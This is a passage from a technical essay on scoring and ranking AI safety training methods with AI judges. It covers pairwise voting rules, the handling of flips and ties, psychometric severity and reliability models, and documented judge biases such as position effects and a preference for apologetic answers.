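The number of clear verdicts, w + l, is the same for every ranking, so the ranking with the fewest contradictions is the one with the largest sum of margins. In the five-prompt example, there are 14 clear verdicts and the margins for the ranking A, B, C add up to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so (14 - 6) ÷ 2 gives the four contradictions counted earlier.

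Borda's rule qualifies if flips earn half a point and every method answers the same n prompts. Since w + l + f = n, a method's points against one rival are w + f/2 = (n + m) ÷ 2. With k methods in total,

Borda score = n(k - 1) ÷ 2 + (sum of the method's margins) ÷ 2

The first term is the same for every method, so only the margins affect the order. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) state the same result in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* for elections in which every voter ranks all the candidates. A method that skipped some prompts would have a smaller first term and could drop in the ranking for that reason alone. If flips earned no points, a method would lose half a point for each flip, as in the strict win rate. An evaluator can avoid both problems by scoring a win as 1, a loss as -1, and a flip or missing comparison as 0.

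Rules based on the share of clear verdicts that a method wins don't have this property. In the earlier example, method A had 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 flips against the original model, and method B had 62 wins, 30 losses and 8 flips. Suppose A and B also split their direct comparisons evenly.

| Score, over both opponents | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of margins | 20 | 32 | B |
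| Average win rate, flips as half-wins | 55.0% | 58.0% | B |
| Average win rate, flips dropped | 62.5% | 58.7% | A |

The margin doesn't show how many clear verdicts produced it. A method with 10 wins, no losses and 90 flips has the same margin as one with 55 wins and 45 losses, but the first result has a z-score of 3.2 and the second only 1.0. Evaluators need the separate counts of wins and losses to test whether a lead could be due to chance.

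### Margins or winning votes

Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether to measure a defeat by its margin or by the number of votes for the winner ("winning votes"). The two measures order defeats by size in the same way if every voter ranks every candidate without ties, but can order them differently if some voters rank candidates as tied.

The minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, shows the difference. Suppose three methods have these results on 100 prompts:

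| Result | Wins | Losses | Flips | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 30 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| B beats C | 55 | 41 | 4 | 14 |
| C beats A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

C wins by margins because its defeat, 14, is the smallest. B wins by winning votes because only 30 prompts went against it. B benefits from the 64 flips in its comparison with A. If half of each pair's flips had been wins and half losses, the winning votes would have been 62, 57 and 60, and C would have won under either measure.

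Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, turn this into a general argument. They consider rules whose result stays the same when every ballot is copied the same number of times. Such a rule depends only on margins if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the result must not change when a voter who is indifferent between all the candidates is added. Second, it must not change when two voters break the same tie in opposite ways. Minimax with winning votes meets the first condition but not the second.

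The second condition is attractive for AI judges because a rerun can easily turn one flip into a win for A and another into a win for B. Tactical voting isn't a concern here because the ballots come from prompts, not people. A common argument for winning votes therefore doesn't apply, namely that they give people less reason to tactically leave rivals unranked.

The two versions of minimax can differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. In one database of 22,477 mostly small online polls, 6,050 had no Condorcet winner, and the two versions chose different winners in 9% of those. Two databases of political elections, with tens of thousands of voters in a typical election, had only three such cases among 822 elections.

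### Cycles and the choice of baseline

In the table above, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An inconsistent judge could produce such a cycle, but cycles can also come from combining the votes of voters who are each consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the standard example. One voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majority voting then produces the same cycle, with each option beating the next by 2 to 1. In safety testing, the three voters might be prompts about weapons, fraud and self-harm.

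A single model may also apply different standards on different calls. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in a model's choices can come from several coherent orderings, whereas most earlier work treated them as noise around a single ordering. Combining different criteria can also produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length as voters comparing models in each subject of an exam benchmark, counted near-ties as abstentions, and found widespread cycles. However, the test was lenient, because a subject counted as having a cycle if any three of the six measures produced one.

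Cycles are a particular problem for evaluators who compare every method with one fixed baseline. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on 60% of prompts:

| Baseline | Win rates of the other two | Resulting order | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B 40%, C 60% | C above B | B beats C |
| B | A 60%, C 40% | A above C | C beats A |
| C | A 40%, B 60% | B above A | A beats B |

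Each baseline puts the other two methods in the opposite order to their direct comparison. More prompts would not help.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for preference cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model with the same baseline. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models with one another, called it twice in each order and averaged its preferences. The averaged results contained no cycles. When the researchers used only one call per comparison, with the answers in random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

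Even without a cycle, the ranking depended on the baseline. The researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of models kept the same rank every time. Win rates can also vary by opponent in ways that a single strength score per model can't explain. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. When models are nearly equal in strength, small discrepancies like this can change their order.

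Contradictions were more common on individual prompts, but most involved ties. The researchers counted an averaged preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on three similar models were inconsistent on 8.5% of prompts with this rule and 2.9% without it. The higher figure includes cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge that can't detect small differences would naturally produce such cases, because two undetectable differences can add up to a detectable one. Recording flips as ties can therefore make a judge look more contradictory than it is.

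Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to these contradictions but isn't the only cause. For the three similar models, the judge preferred the same answers in both orders on 217 prompts, and only one of those prompts contained a contradiction, compared with 67 of the other 588. That one prompt is thin evidence for a second cause. The difference between the groups also doesn't prove that position bias caused the other 67, since close answers make the judge more likely both to change its preference with the order and to contradict itself. Asking the judge to reason first made its preferences more consistent across orders but raised the number of contradictory prompts from 68 to 153.

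The researchers' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model faces every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. This raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.632 to 0.684, or from 0.821 to 0.863 when both approaches also corrected for answer length. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the first gain means about five fewer pairs in the wrong order and the second about four. Rounding near-even preferences to ties mattered even less, lowering tau from 0.684 to 0.674, a difference of one pair.

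A full round robin of 20 models needs 190 pairings, compared with 19 when every model faces a single baseline. The researchers also tested a smaller tournament in which each new model faces only about five opponents of similar strength, and its rankings agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the full round robin's did. Neither design eliminates cycles. Both average results over several opponents, so the ranking no longer depends on one baseline, but it still depends on which models take part.

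Holliday and Pacuit recommend Split Cycle, which removes the win with the smallest margin from each cycle and keeps the rest. In the earlier cycle with margins of 24, 14 and 20, it removes B's win over C, which leaves C undefeated. The rule doesn't always produce a full ranking, which may be an advantage when the verdicts don't support one.

### Circular triads as a test of a judge

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed testing a judge by counting its cycles of three, or circular triads. Suppose the judge has picked a winner for every pair of n items, and item i has s_i wins. The number of circular triads is

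T = n(n - 1)(n - 2) ÷ 6 - sum of s_i(s_i - 1) ÷ 2

The first term counts all groups of three. The second term counts the groups without a cycle, because exactly one item in each of them beats the other two. The coefficient of consistency is 1 - T ÷ T_max, where T_max, the largest possible T, is n(n² - 1) ÷ 24 for odd n and n(n² - 4) ÷ 24 for even n.

If five answers have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the number of cyclic groups of three, T, is 10 - 8 = 2. The maximum is 5, so the coefficient is 1 - 2/5 = 0.6. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would average 0.5, because a quarter of all groups of three would form cycles on average. The coin-tossing average is 0.75 for three answers and 0.25 for ten, so a high coefficient is weak evidence of consistency when there are only a few answers.

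*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) used the coefficient to test three models that decided which of two people should get housing help or emergency care first. Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. A judge can be consistent within every run and still change its rankings between runs. For example, a judge that used a new random ranking for each run would score a perfect 1 every time, even though the rankings were unrelated.

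A judge can also score 1 by being consistently biased. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never create a cycle unless two answers had the same length. A judge that always picked the first answer would also avoid cycles if the evaluator listed A before B, A before C and B before C. The evaluator should therefore randomize the order within each pair or show each pair in both orders.

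Flips complicate the count because the formula requires a winner for every pair. Pokharel and colleagues show how to estimate the coefficient from incomplete data, using only groups in which the judge has compared all three pairs. The estimate is unbiased if the missing pairs are random. Treating flips as missing would break that condition and probably make the judge look more consistent than it is, because it would remove the close pairs, where cycles are most likely.

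### Kemeny's ranking as the most probable one

Kemeny's rule also has a statistical justification, which Peyton Young traced back to Condorcet. Suppose the methods have a true order, and each verdict independently matches it with the same probability p, above one half. If a ranking contradicts D of N verdicts, the probability of seeing those verdicts when that ranking is the true one is

p^(N - D) × (1 - p)^D

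The verdicts are most probable under the ranking with the smallest D, so Kemeny's ranking is the best guess. In the five-prompt example, the ranking A, B, C has four contradictions and A, C, B has five. With p = 0.7, the verdicts are about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) as probable under the first ranking as under the second, so the evidence for the first is weak.

Position bias can make Kemeny's rule rank the weaker method first. Suppose method B is stronger than A by 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the judge favors the first answer by 0.5 on the same scale, and the evaluator always shows A's answer first. The judge then prefers A 55% of the time, and adding prompts makes Kemeny's rule more likely to rank A above B. Showing each method's answer first on half the prompts would tend to put B ahead.

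Balancing the order still doesn't satisfy all of the model's assumptions. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which uses cycles to find and filter out unreliable verdicts, acknowledges that AI judges make more errors on some prompts than others and may weigh several qualities at once. If a cycle reflects a real difference between kinds of prompt, no single ranking is correct for all of them. Kemeny's rule still finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, but that ranking is a compromise between the different kinds of prompt.

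### How much the choice of rule has mattered

In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six GPT and Claude models ranked their own and one another's answers. The researchers combined the six rankings for each question under several voting rules and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The voters were judges instead of prompts, and each gave a full ranking, so there were no flips. The table shows the average Kendall's tau on a set of general questions.

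| Rule | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Dodgson | 0.370 |
| Kemeny | 0.362 |
| Borda | 0.348 |
| Copeland | 0.322 |
| Best single judge | 0.291 |
| Instant runoff | -0.237 |

Dodgson's rule ranks candidates by how few ballot changes would make each one a Condorcet winner. Gao and colleagues prefer Kemeny's rule, which did best on another measure of agreement and was the most reliable across their datasets. But the first four rules are within 0.05 of one another, while a single rule's results had a standard deviation of about 0.35 across questions.

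Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, is the exception. It ignores most of each ballot, and with only six voters it must often break ties. These two problems could explain a tau near zero, but a clearly negative tau suggests a possible error in converting the order of elimination into a ranking.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models that each attempted four sets of mathematics problems 80 times. The answers were either right or wrong, so the study did not test AI judges. The average tau between a method's ranking and the ranking by accuracy was 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the problem set, and 19 to 34 methods matched the accuracy ranking exactly. Some versions of minimax and of Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with low Borda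 scores, were among the methods whose rankings differed most from it. With one attempt per problem, the best method on each set reached a tau of only 0.78 to 0.86, so having too few attempts usually changed the ranking more than the choice of rule did.

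## Psychometric models of severity and reliability

Examiners who grade essays or watch medical students treat patients have long known that some of them are stricter than others. One examiner can rarely grade every candidate, so a candidate's mark depends partly on who graded the work. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes, addresses this by estimating how strict each rater is before averaging the marks. Researchers have begun to apply psychometric models to AI judges.

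### Severity and inconsistency

A severe judge gives every answer a worse score than other judges would, by about the same amount each time, while an inconsistent judge's scores vary unpredictably. Like position bias, severity doesn't average out as the judge grades more answers.

Severity does little harm to a comparison when every judge grades every method's answers, because it raises all the averages together. The trouble starts when judges grade different answers. Suppose judge 1 grades both methods, while the more severe judge 2 grades only method A:

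| Average harm score | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20 | 34 | 27 |
| Method B | 24 | none | 24 |

Method B looks safer than method A by 3 points, but judge 1, the only judge that graded both, rated A safer by 4. Judge 2 rated A's answers 14 points more harmful than judge 1 did, so subtracting 14 from judge 2's scores restores the correct order. If judge 1 had graded only B and judge 2 only A, no calculation could separate the judges' severity from the methods' harm.

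An evaluator can end up with such data by accident when a provider updates a judge. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered audit of AI essay graders, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. If a school had used the old version one year and the new one the next, its pupils would have seemed to get much worse. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would have detected four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

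### The many-facet Rasch model

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, modeled test results by giving each person an ability and each question a difficulty. The log-odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty. The many-facet version, which Mike Linacre published in 1989, adds a term for each rater. For harm ratings, it can take this form:

log-odds of category k rather than k - 1 = answer's harmfulness - item's difficulty + judge's severity - threshold for k

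An item is one question on the judge's form, such as "Does this give usable instructions?" Its difficulty is how harmful the answer being judged must be before judges tend to say yes. The thresholds apply to scales with several categories and are unnecessary for yes-or-no questions.

Suppose an answer has a harmfulness of 0.5 and the item a difficulty of 1.0. A judge with a severity of 0.8 has log-odds of 0.3 and returns yes 57% of the time, while a judge with a severity of -0.8 does so 21% of the time. For a much safer answer, with a harmfulness of -3, the rates are 4% and 1%. The same difference in severity therefore changes the yes rate far more on borderline answers, so subtracting a fixed number of percentage points from a severe judge's rate would not correct for it accurately.

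Fit statistics show how well a judge follows the model. If the model gives a probability p that a judge says yes, the squared error is (1 - p)² for a yes and p² for a no, and it should average p(1 - p). The two usual statistics are

outfit = average of (squared error ÷ p(1 - p))

infit = sum of squared errors ÷ sum of p(1 - p)

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Suppose a judge grades 20 answers. The model gives a 50% chance of a yes on 19 of them and a 5% chance on the last, but the judge says yes to the last one. The judge's infit is 1.18, but its outfit is 1.9, because outfit gives much more weight to unexpected grades on clear cases.

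A common rule of thumb accepts fit values from 0.5 to 1.5. A judge above that range is erratic, and the evaluator should read its most surprising verdicts before deciding whether to drop it. A severe judge with good fit can stay, because the model corrects for its severity. But fit measures how well a judge matches the panel's overall pattern, so if most judges share an error, the one that avoids it may have the worst fit. Dawid-Skene also has this weakness.

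Infit values below 0.5 mean that the verdicts are too predictable, often because they aren't independent. In the essay audit, infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Each judge had given five marks for different skills in a single call, so a general impression of the essay could influence all five (a halo effect). Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the leftover correlation between marks, from 0.31 to 0.16. An evaluator who asks five safety questions in one call may likewise get much less evidence than five independent answers would provide.

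### Where to spend the next 1,000 calls

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, estimates how much a score would change with different prompts, judges or runs. It does this by splitting the variance of the scores into a part for each source of variation.

Suppose judges compare each method's answer with the original model's answer and score it from 0 to 100. Methods A and B face the same prompts, judges and answer orders, and each order appears equally often. An earlier test of many methods gave these variances:

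| Source | Variance | Effect on the gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 25 | The real difference |
| Prompt | 400 | Cancels |
| Judge (severity) | 150 | Cancels |
| Order | 50 | Cancels |
| Method × prompt | 300 | Shrinks with more prompts |
| Method × judge | 4 | Shrinks only with more judges |
| Method × prompt × judge | 100 | Shrinks with more prompts or judges |
| Run | 200 | Shrinks with more prompts, judges or runs |

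The method × judge variance is large when some judges favor one method and others favor another. With p prompts, j judges and r runs, the error variance of each method's average, for the purpose of comparing methods, is

300/p + 4/j + 100/(p × j) + 200/(p × j × r)

The evaluator has already made 1,000 calls, using 250 prompts, two judges and one run for each method. The error variance is 3.8 for each method, so the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 3.8), or 2.8 points. The table shows the effect of another 1,000 calls, both with these figures and with a method × judge variance of 1 instead of 4.

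| Use of the next 1,000 calls | Standard error, variance 4 | Standard error, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 250 more prompts | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Two more judges | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| A second run of every call | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Adding judges helps most if the method × judge variance is above 2.4, and adding prompts helps most if it is below. Repeats help least in both cases. The variance is very hard to estimate from only two judges, so an evaluator without an earlier estimate has good reason to add one or two judges first.

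The same figures show why a ranking can be reliable when the scores behind it are not. When methods are compared, the prompt and judge variances cancel, and the share of variance that reflects real differences is 25 ÷ (25 + 3.8), or 0.87. In a single method's score, the prompt and judge variances add 400/250 and 150/2 to the error, and the share drops to 0.24.

In the essay audit, 12 judges each graded, three times, 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Differences between essays on the same prompt made up 56.7% of the variance, judge severity 16.7%, judges' differing views of particular essays 14.3%, and repeat runs 7.8%. On these figures, a single mark from a randomly chosen judge has a reliability of about 0.59. Averaging three marks from that judge raises reliability to only 0.62, but averaging one mark from each of three judges raises it to 0.81.

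### How large and how constant severity is

Compared with human marks, the audit's judges ranged from 30 points too generous (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points too harsh (Sonnet 4.6). Yet every judge's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so an evaluator who chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed the 219-point gap between these two judges.

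On four sets of English essays, two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the harshest and most generous of 11 AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. The extremes of 11 judges will naturally differ more than two people do, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity, a fairer comparison, was still 8 to 15 times the human figure.

AI judges also differ from people in how readily they flag hateful comments. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models answer ten questions about social media comments, on matters ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. More than 11,000 people had already answered the same questions, so the researchers could place the models on the human scale. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily, with a correlation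 of 0.52. (The paper uses "severity" in the opposite sense, for raters who are slow to flag.)

However, a single severity score for each judge missed a lot of variation between questions and between groups. The models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely than their overall severity predicted to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from the prediction. Severity also varied with the group a comment was about. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily.

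Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to flag. The largest change, for GPT-OSS 120B, divided the odds of a higher rating by 1.84, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%.

The essay audit also found that a constant shift was too simple a model of severity. On two of the four English sets, every judge was more generous to weak essays than to strong ones, relative to human marks. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth the pattern was mostly reversed.

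Correcting for severity still helped. With 100 human-marked Portuguese essays to estimate each judge's shift, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Before the correction, the harsh judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

### What reliability figures leave out

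The Rasch model belongs to a larger family called item response theory. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used another member, the graded response model:

P(score of at least k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(-a(θ - b_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the text, b_k is the threshold for score k, and a is how sharply the scores respond to quality. The Rasch model assumes a is the same throughout. Choi and colleagues gave seven judges four versions of each instruction: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. Each version had its own a and thresholds, but each text kept the same θ across versions.

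They calculated two figures. The first, reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and they accepted values of at least 0.7. The second measures how much the spread of quality within each score changes between versions of the instruction, and they accepted values up to 0.10. A judge can pass one test and fail the other. When GPT-4o-mini graded the fluency of summaries, its reliability was 0.89, but its second figure was 0.60. When grading the quality of generated images, all seven judges had a reliability of at least 0.80, but none passed the second test.

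Sensitivity to wording and low reliability seemed to need different remedies. When GPT-4o graded how natural a dialogue sounded, its sensitivity to wording fell from 0.28 to 0.01 with more detailed instructions and a request to reason first. Replacing the three-point scale with a five-point one raised the judges' reliability on the same question from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95.

Reliability does not show whether judges measure the right thing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the ratings that 17 open LLMs and eight people gave to 1,600 news summaries. Reliability was 0.95 for the LLMs and 0.86 for the people. Most of that difference comes from panel size, since 17 people as consistent as those eight would reach about 0.93.

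The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. Random error explains little of the disagreement, because correcting for it would raise the correlation to just 0.41. The choice of raters explains more, since the rank correlation was 0.69 when the researchers compared the three human experts with the seven largest models.

Cong and colleagues then used the Rasch model to identify hard rating tasks, meaning those where the ratings were far from the model's predictions even after it allowed for the summary's quality and the raters' severity. How hard a task was for people was almost unrelated to how hard it was for AI judges (rank correlation 0.09). The AI judges had the most trouble judging whether a summary's facts matched the source, which was hard for them on 75% of summaries and for people on 51%. Judging whether a summary was well organized was hard for AI judges on 35%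 of summaries and for people on 57%. If an evaluator sends human reviewers only the cases that AI judges disagree on, the remaining cases may therefore still be hard for people.

Removing raters with an infit or outfit outside 0.5 to 1.5 hardly changed these results. But the researchers kept the original quality estimates instead of refitting the model, so the test doesn't show whether dropping poorly fitting judges improves the scores.

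### When two labels are defensible

Some flips come from ambiguity in the question, not from the judge. In the earlier example, a table of how much chocolate is dangerous for a dog could help a worried owner or a poisoner, so a careful person might accept either "harmful" or "safe". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Raters are usually given a forced choice, in which they must pick one label, but they can instead give a response set, in which they mark every label that is defensible.

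A forced choice can make the wrong judge look best. Suppose many people rate the chocolate table, and two judges rate it many times each:

| | People | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "harmful" is defensible | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Only "safe" is defensible | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Either is defensible | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Pick "harmful" when forced to choose | 30% | 60% | 30% |

Judge X agrees exactly with people about which labels are defensible. But when both are defensible and only one can be chosen, people pick "safe" four times out of five and X picks "harmful" four times out of five. Judge Y's forced choices match the human ones perfectly, but it never identifies both labels as defensible.

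An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices can't in general reveal the response sets behind them unless the form has a separate option for every possible set, including one like "either label is defensible". In simulations, evaluators with that option chose a judge as well using one human rating per answer as they did using three without it.

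The earlier version also tested five judges on a public set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who didn't choose "toxic" would still have accepted that label. At an assumed rate of 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were the most consistent with the human ones. At 40%, Mistral Small was consistent on every comment and Sonnet on only 42%, but Sonnet still ranked highest on ordinary agreement with the forced choices.

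This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that called nearly everything toxic would produce the same pattern. Mistral Small's consistency was only 6% when the assumed chance was zero, and a high assumed chance makes nearly every comment count as toxic. The final version provides stronger evidence. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, forced-choice validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

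Response sets show which answers are ambiguous, but the evaluator still has to decide how to count them. In the example, 70% of people accept "harmful" as a label for the chocolate table, but only 30% choose it when they must pick one label. The table therefore counts as harmful if the rule is that most people accept the label, but not if the rule is a majority vote on forced choices.

### Is there one scale of safety?

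A Rasch model gives each answer a single harmfulness value, but an answer can be harmful in unrelated ways. Suppose method A leaves bad medical advice in 10% of answers and method B leaves insults in 10%. Judge 1 catches 90% of the bad advice and 30% of the insults, and judge 2 does the reverse. Each judge flags 6% of all answers, so the model estimates that the judges are equally severe and the methods equally harmful. If the evaluator replaces judge 2 with a copy of judge 1, the share of answers flagged becomes 9% for A and 3% for B. Adjusting for severity can't correct this, because the two judges now agree perfectly.

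One reply is that a plain harmful-response rate also puts every kind of harm on one scale, without testing whether they belong on one. A Rasch analysis can at least detect the problem if the panel is varied enough. Sachdeva and Boudol follow a tradition that treats poor fit as information about the questions or the raters rather than a reason to make the Rasch model more flexible. Their own results provided such information by identifying which questions and which groups of people the models treated differently.

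One scale may still be close enough for ranking. Sachdeva and Boudol built a second scale from the nine models' ratings alone. It spaced the questions differently from the human scale, but the two scales ranked 5,990 comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Those comments ranged from supportive to genocidal, though, so they were much easier to rank than two versions of one model would be.

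Choi and colleagues' results suggest that correcting for judges' severity works better on some tasks than others. When judges graded how well organized summaries were, their quality estimates rose with the human scores, so rescaling could remove much of the difference. When they graded edited images, their estimates sometimes leveled off or fell as the human scores rose. The judges may have been assessing something else, which no severity term can correct.

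An evaluator can also give each judge a separate severity for each kind of harm. This accounts for a judge that is strict about medical advice and lenient about insults, but it requires enough verdicts on each kind. It also doesn't determine how many insults are as bad as one piece of dangerous advice. If methods A and B fail in different ways, their ranking depends on that value judgment. Reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of harm lets readers make the judgment themselves.

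## What the rules do to rankings of safety training methods

The earlier formulas show that a scoring rule can reverse the order of two methods compared with the same baseline only if their flip rates differ by more than their net leads do. Suppose method B has a larger net lead than method A, so the half-tie rate ranks B first. The strict rate ranks A first if B's flip rate is higher than A's by more than the gap between their net leads, and the win-tie rate ranks A first if B's flip rate is lower than A's by more than that gap. If B's net lead is 4 points larger, neither rule can reverse the order while the flip rates are within 4 points of each other.

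### Why safety methods flip at different rates

When an AI judge compares two near-identical refusals, the result tends to be a tie or a flip. A method that mainly teaches refusals will produce many such pairs when compared with a cautious baseline. Safe-completion training will probably produce fewer, because it replaces some refusals with a different kind of answer.

Manoranjan and colleagues found an extreme case in their tests of SHARD, where the judge called 90.6% to 100% of pairs equally harmful, depending on the model and the set of questions. For Llama 3.3 70B on a set of 939 questions, the figure was 99.5%, so the safety ranking of the two versions depends on about five questions.

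Partly helpful safe answers are more likely than flat refusals to cause flips in pointwise grading. An answer that explains in general terms how phishing works, without a usable email, is close to the line between safe and harmful, so a small change in the judge's instructions can move it across. A flat refusal is far from that line. The harmful-response rate of a method that teaches partial help should therefore depend more on how the judge's instructions are worded.

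Apologies have the opposite effect, because they can turn flips into wins. In the margin model, if a judge has a position bias of 0.5 and a real preference of 0.2 for an answer, its verdict flips when the order of the answers is swapped. If the judge treats an apology as a sign of safety and adds 0.6, the preference becomes 0.8, and the apologetic answer wins in both orders. The verdict no longer flips, so no rule for handling flips can correct it.

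SHARD's helpfulness results show how unequal numbers of ties can affect a comparison. Before any training, Manoranjan and colleagues tried two ways of getting more helpful answers to sensitive questions. In SHARD, the model rewrites the question to bring out a legitimate need, then revises its answer. In Benign Intent, which is simpler, they instruct the model to assume that the user means well. They compared the answers from both methods with seven models' original answers to two sets of questions.

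The paper reports wins and losses, so readers can apply all four formulas. The results given here are new calculations, not the paper's. In 10 of the 14 comparisons, all four formulas favor the same approach. The table shows three of the other four comparisons. In the fourth, only the win-tie rate disagrees, and only by 0.2 points.

| Model | Approach | Ties | Strict | Half-tie | Discard | Win-tie |
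|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SHARD | 5.5% | 60.8% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Benign Intent | 40.1% | 36.1% | 56.2% | 60.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SHARD | 18.2% | 44.5% | 53.6% | 54.4% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Benign Intent | 27.8% | 39.6% | 53.5% | 54.8% | 67.4% |
| Phi-4 | SHARD | 34.1% | 46.2% | 63.3% | 70.1% | 80.3% |
| Phi-4 | Benign Intent | 25.8% | 51.5% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 77.3% |

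On Llama 3.1 8B, SHARD leads by 7 points on the half-tie rate, but Benign Intent leads by 10 on the win-tie rate. Benign Intent probably tied so often there because the extra instruction left many answers almost unchanged. On the other two models, the two approaches' half-tie rates differ by about a point or less.

### Apologies and panels in pairwise safety judging

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges on pairwise safety verdicts. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, self-harm, toxicity and sexually explicit content. Various models answered the prompts, which gave 2,303 pairs of answers, and three people labeled each pair. The judges agreed with the majority human label on 62% to 71% of pairs.

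The researchers then changed the answers in ways that should not affect safety. In one test, a judge compared an answer with a copy that began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The two were otherwise identical and equally safe, so the correct verdict was always a tie. In a second test, the judge compared answers from two models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when they added the apology to all its answers. They ran the apology tests with the answers in both orders and averaged the results.

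| Judge | Net preference for the copy with an apology | Win-rate change from apologies | Win-rate change from answer order | Verdicts changed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | -4 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | -15 | 3.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | -29 | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 | 4.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | -16 | 0.1% |
| Command R Plus | -2 | 1 | 13 | 0.7% |
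| Command R | -49 | -8 | 0 | 1.6% |

The first column of numbers is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the apologetic copy minus the percentage in which it chose the original. In the answer-order column, a negative number means the judge favored the second answer.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a stock apology raised a model's win rate by 15 points. The effect was smaller than in the first test because two models' answers usually differ in other ways. Copies of one model trained with different methods probably give more similar answers than unrelated models do, so apologies could affect a comparison of training methods more than they affected the second test. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have less of this bias.

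Random flips affected win rates much less than apologies did. At temperature zero, up to 5.7% of a judge's verdicts changed on a rerun, but no win rate moved by more than 0.6 points. Other additions also had less effect than apologies. A fake source lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points, while longer phrasing or a closing offer of help moved it by about 2 points at most.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested three panels that decided by majority vote. One contained the larger model from each company, and another contained the smaller ones. The third contained only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because Claude and Llama had opposite position biases. Every panel agreed with people at least about as well as the best single judge. The three-judge panel was the most resistant to irrelevant changes, but apologies and answer order still affected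 its decisions.

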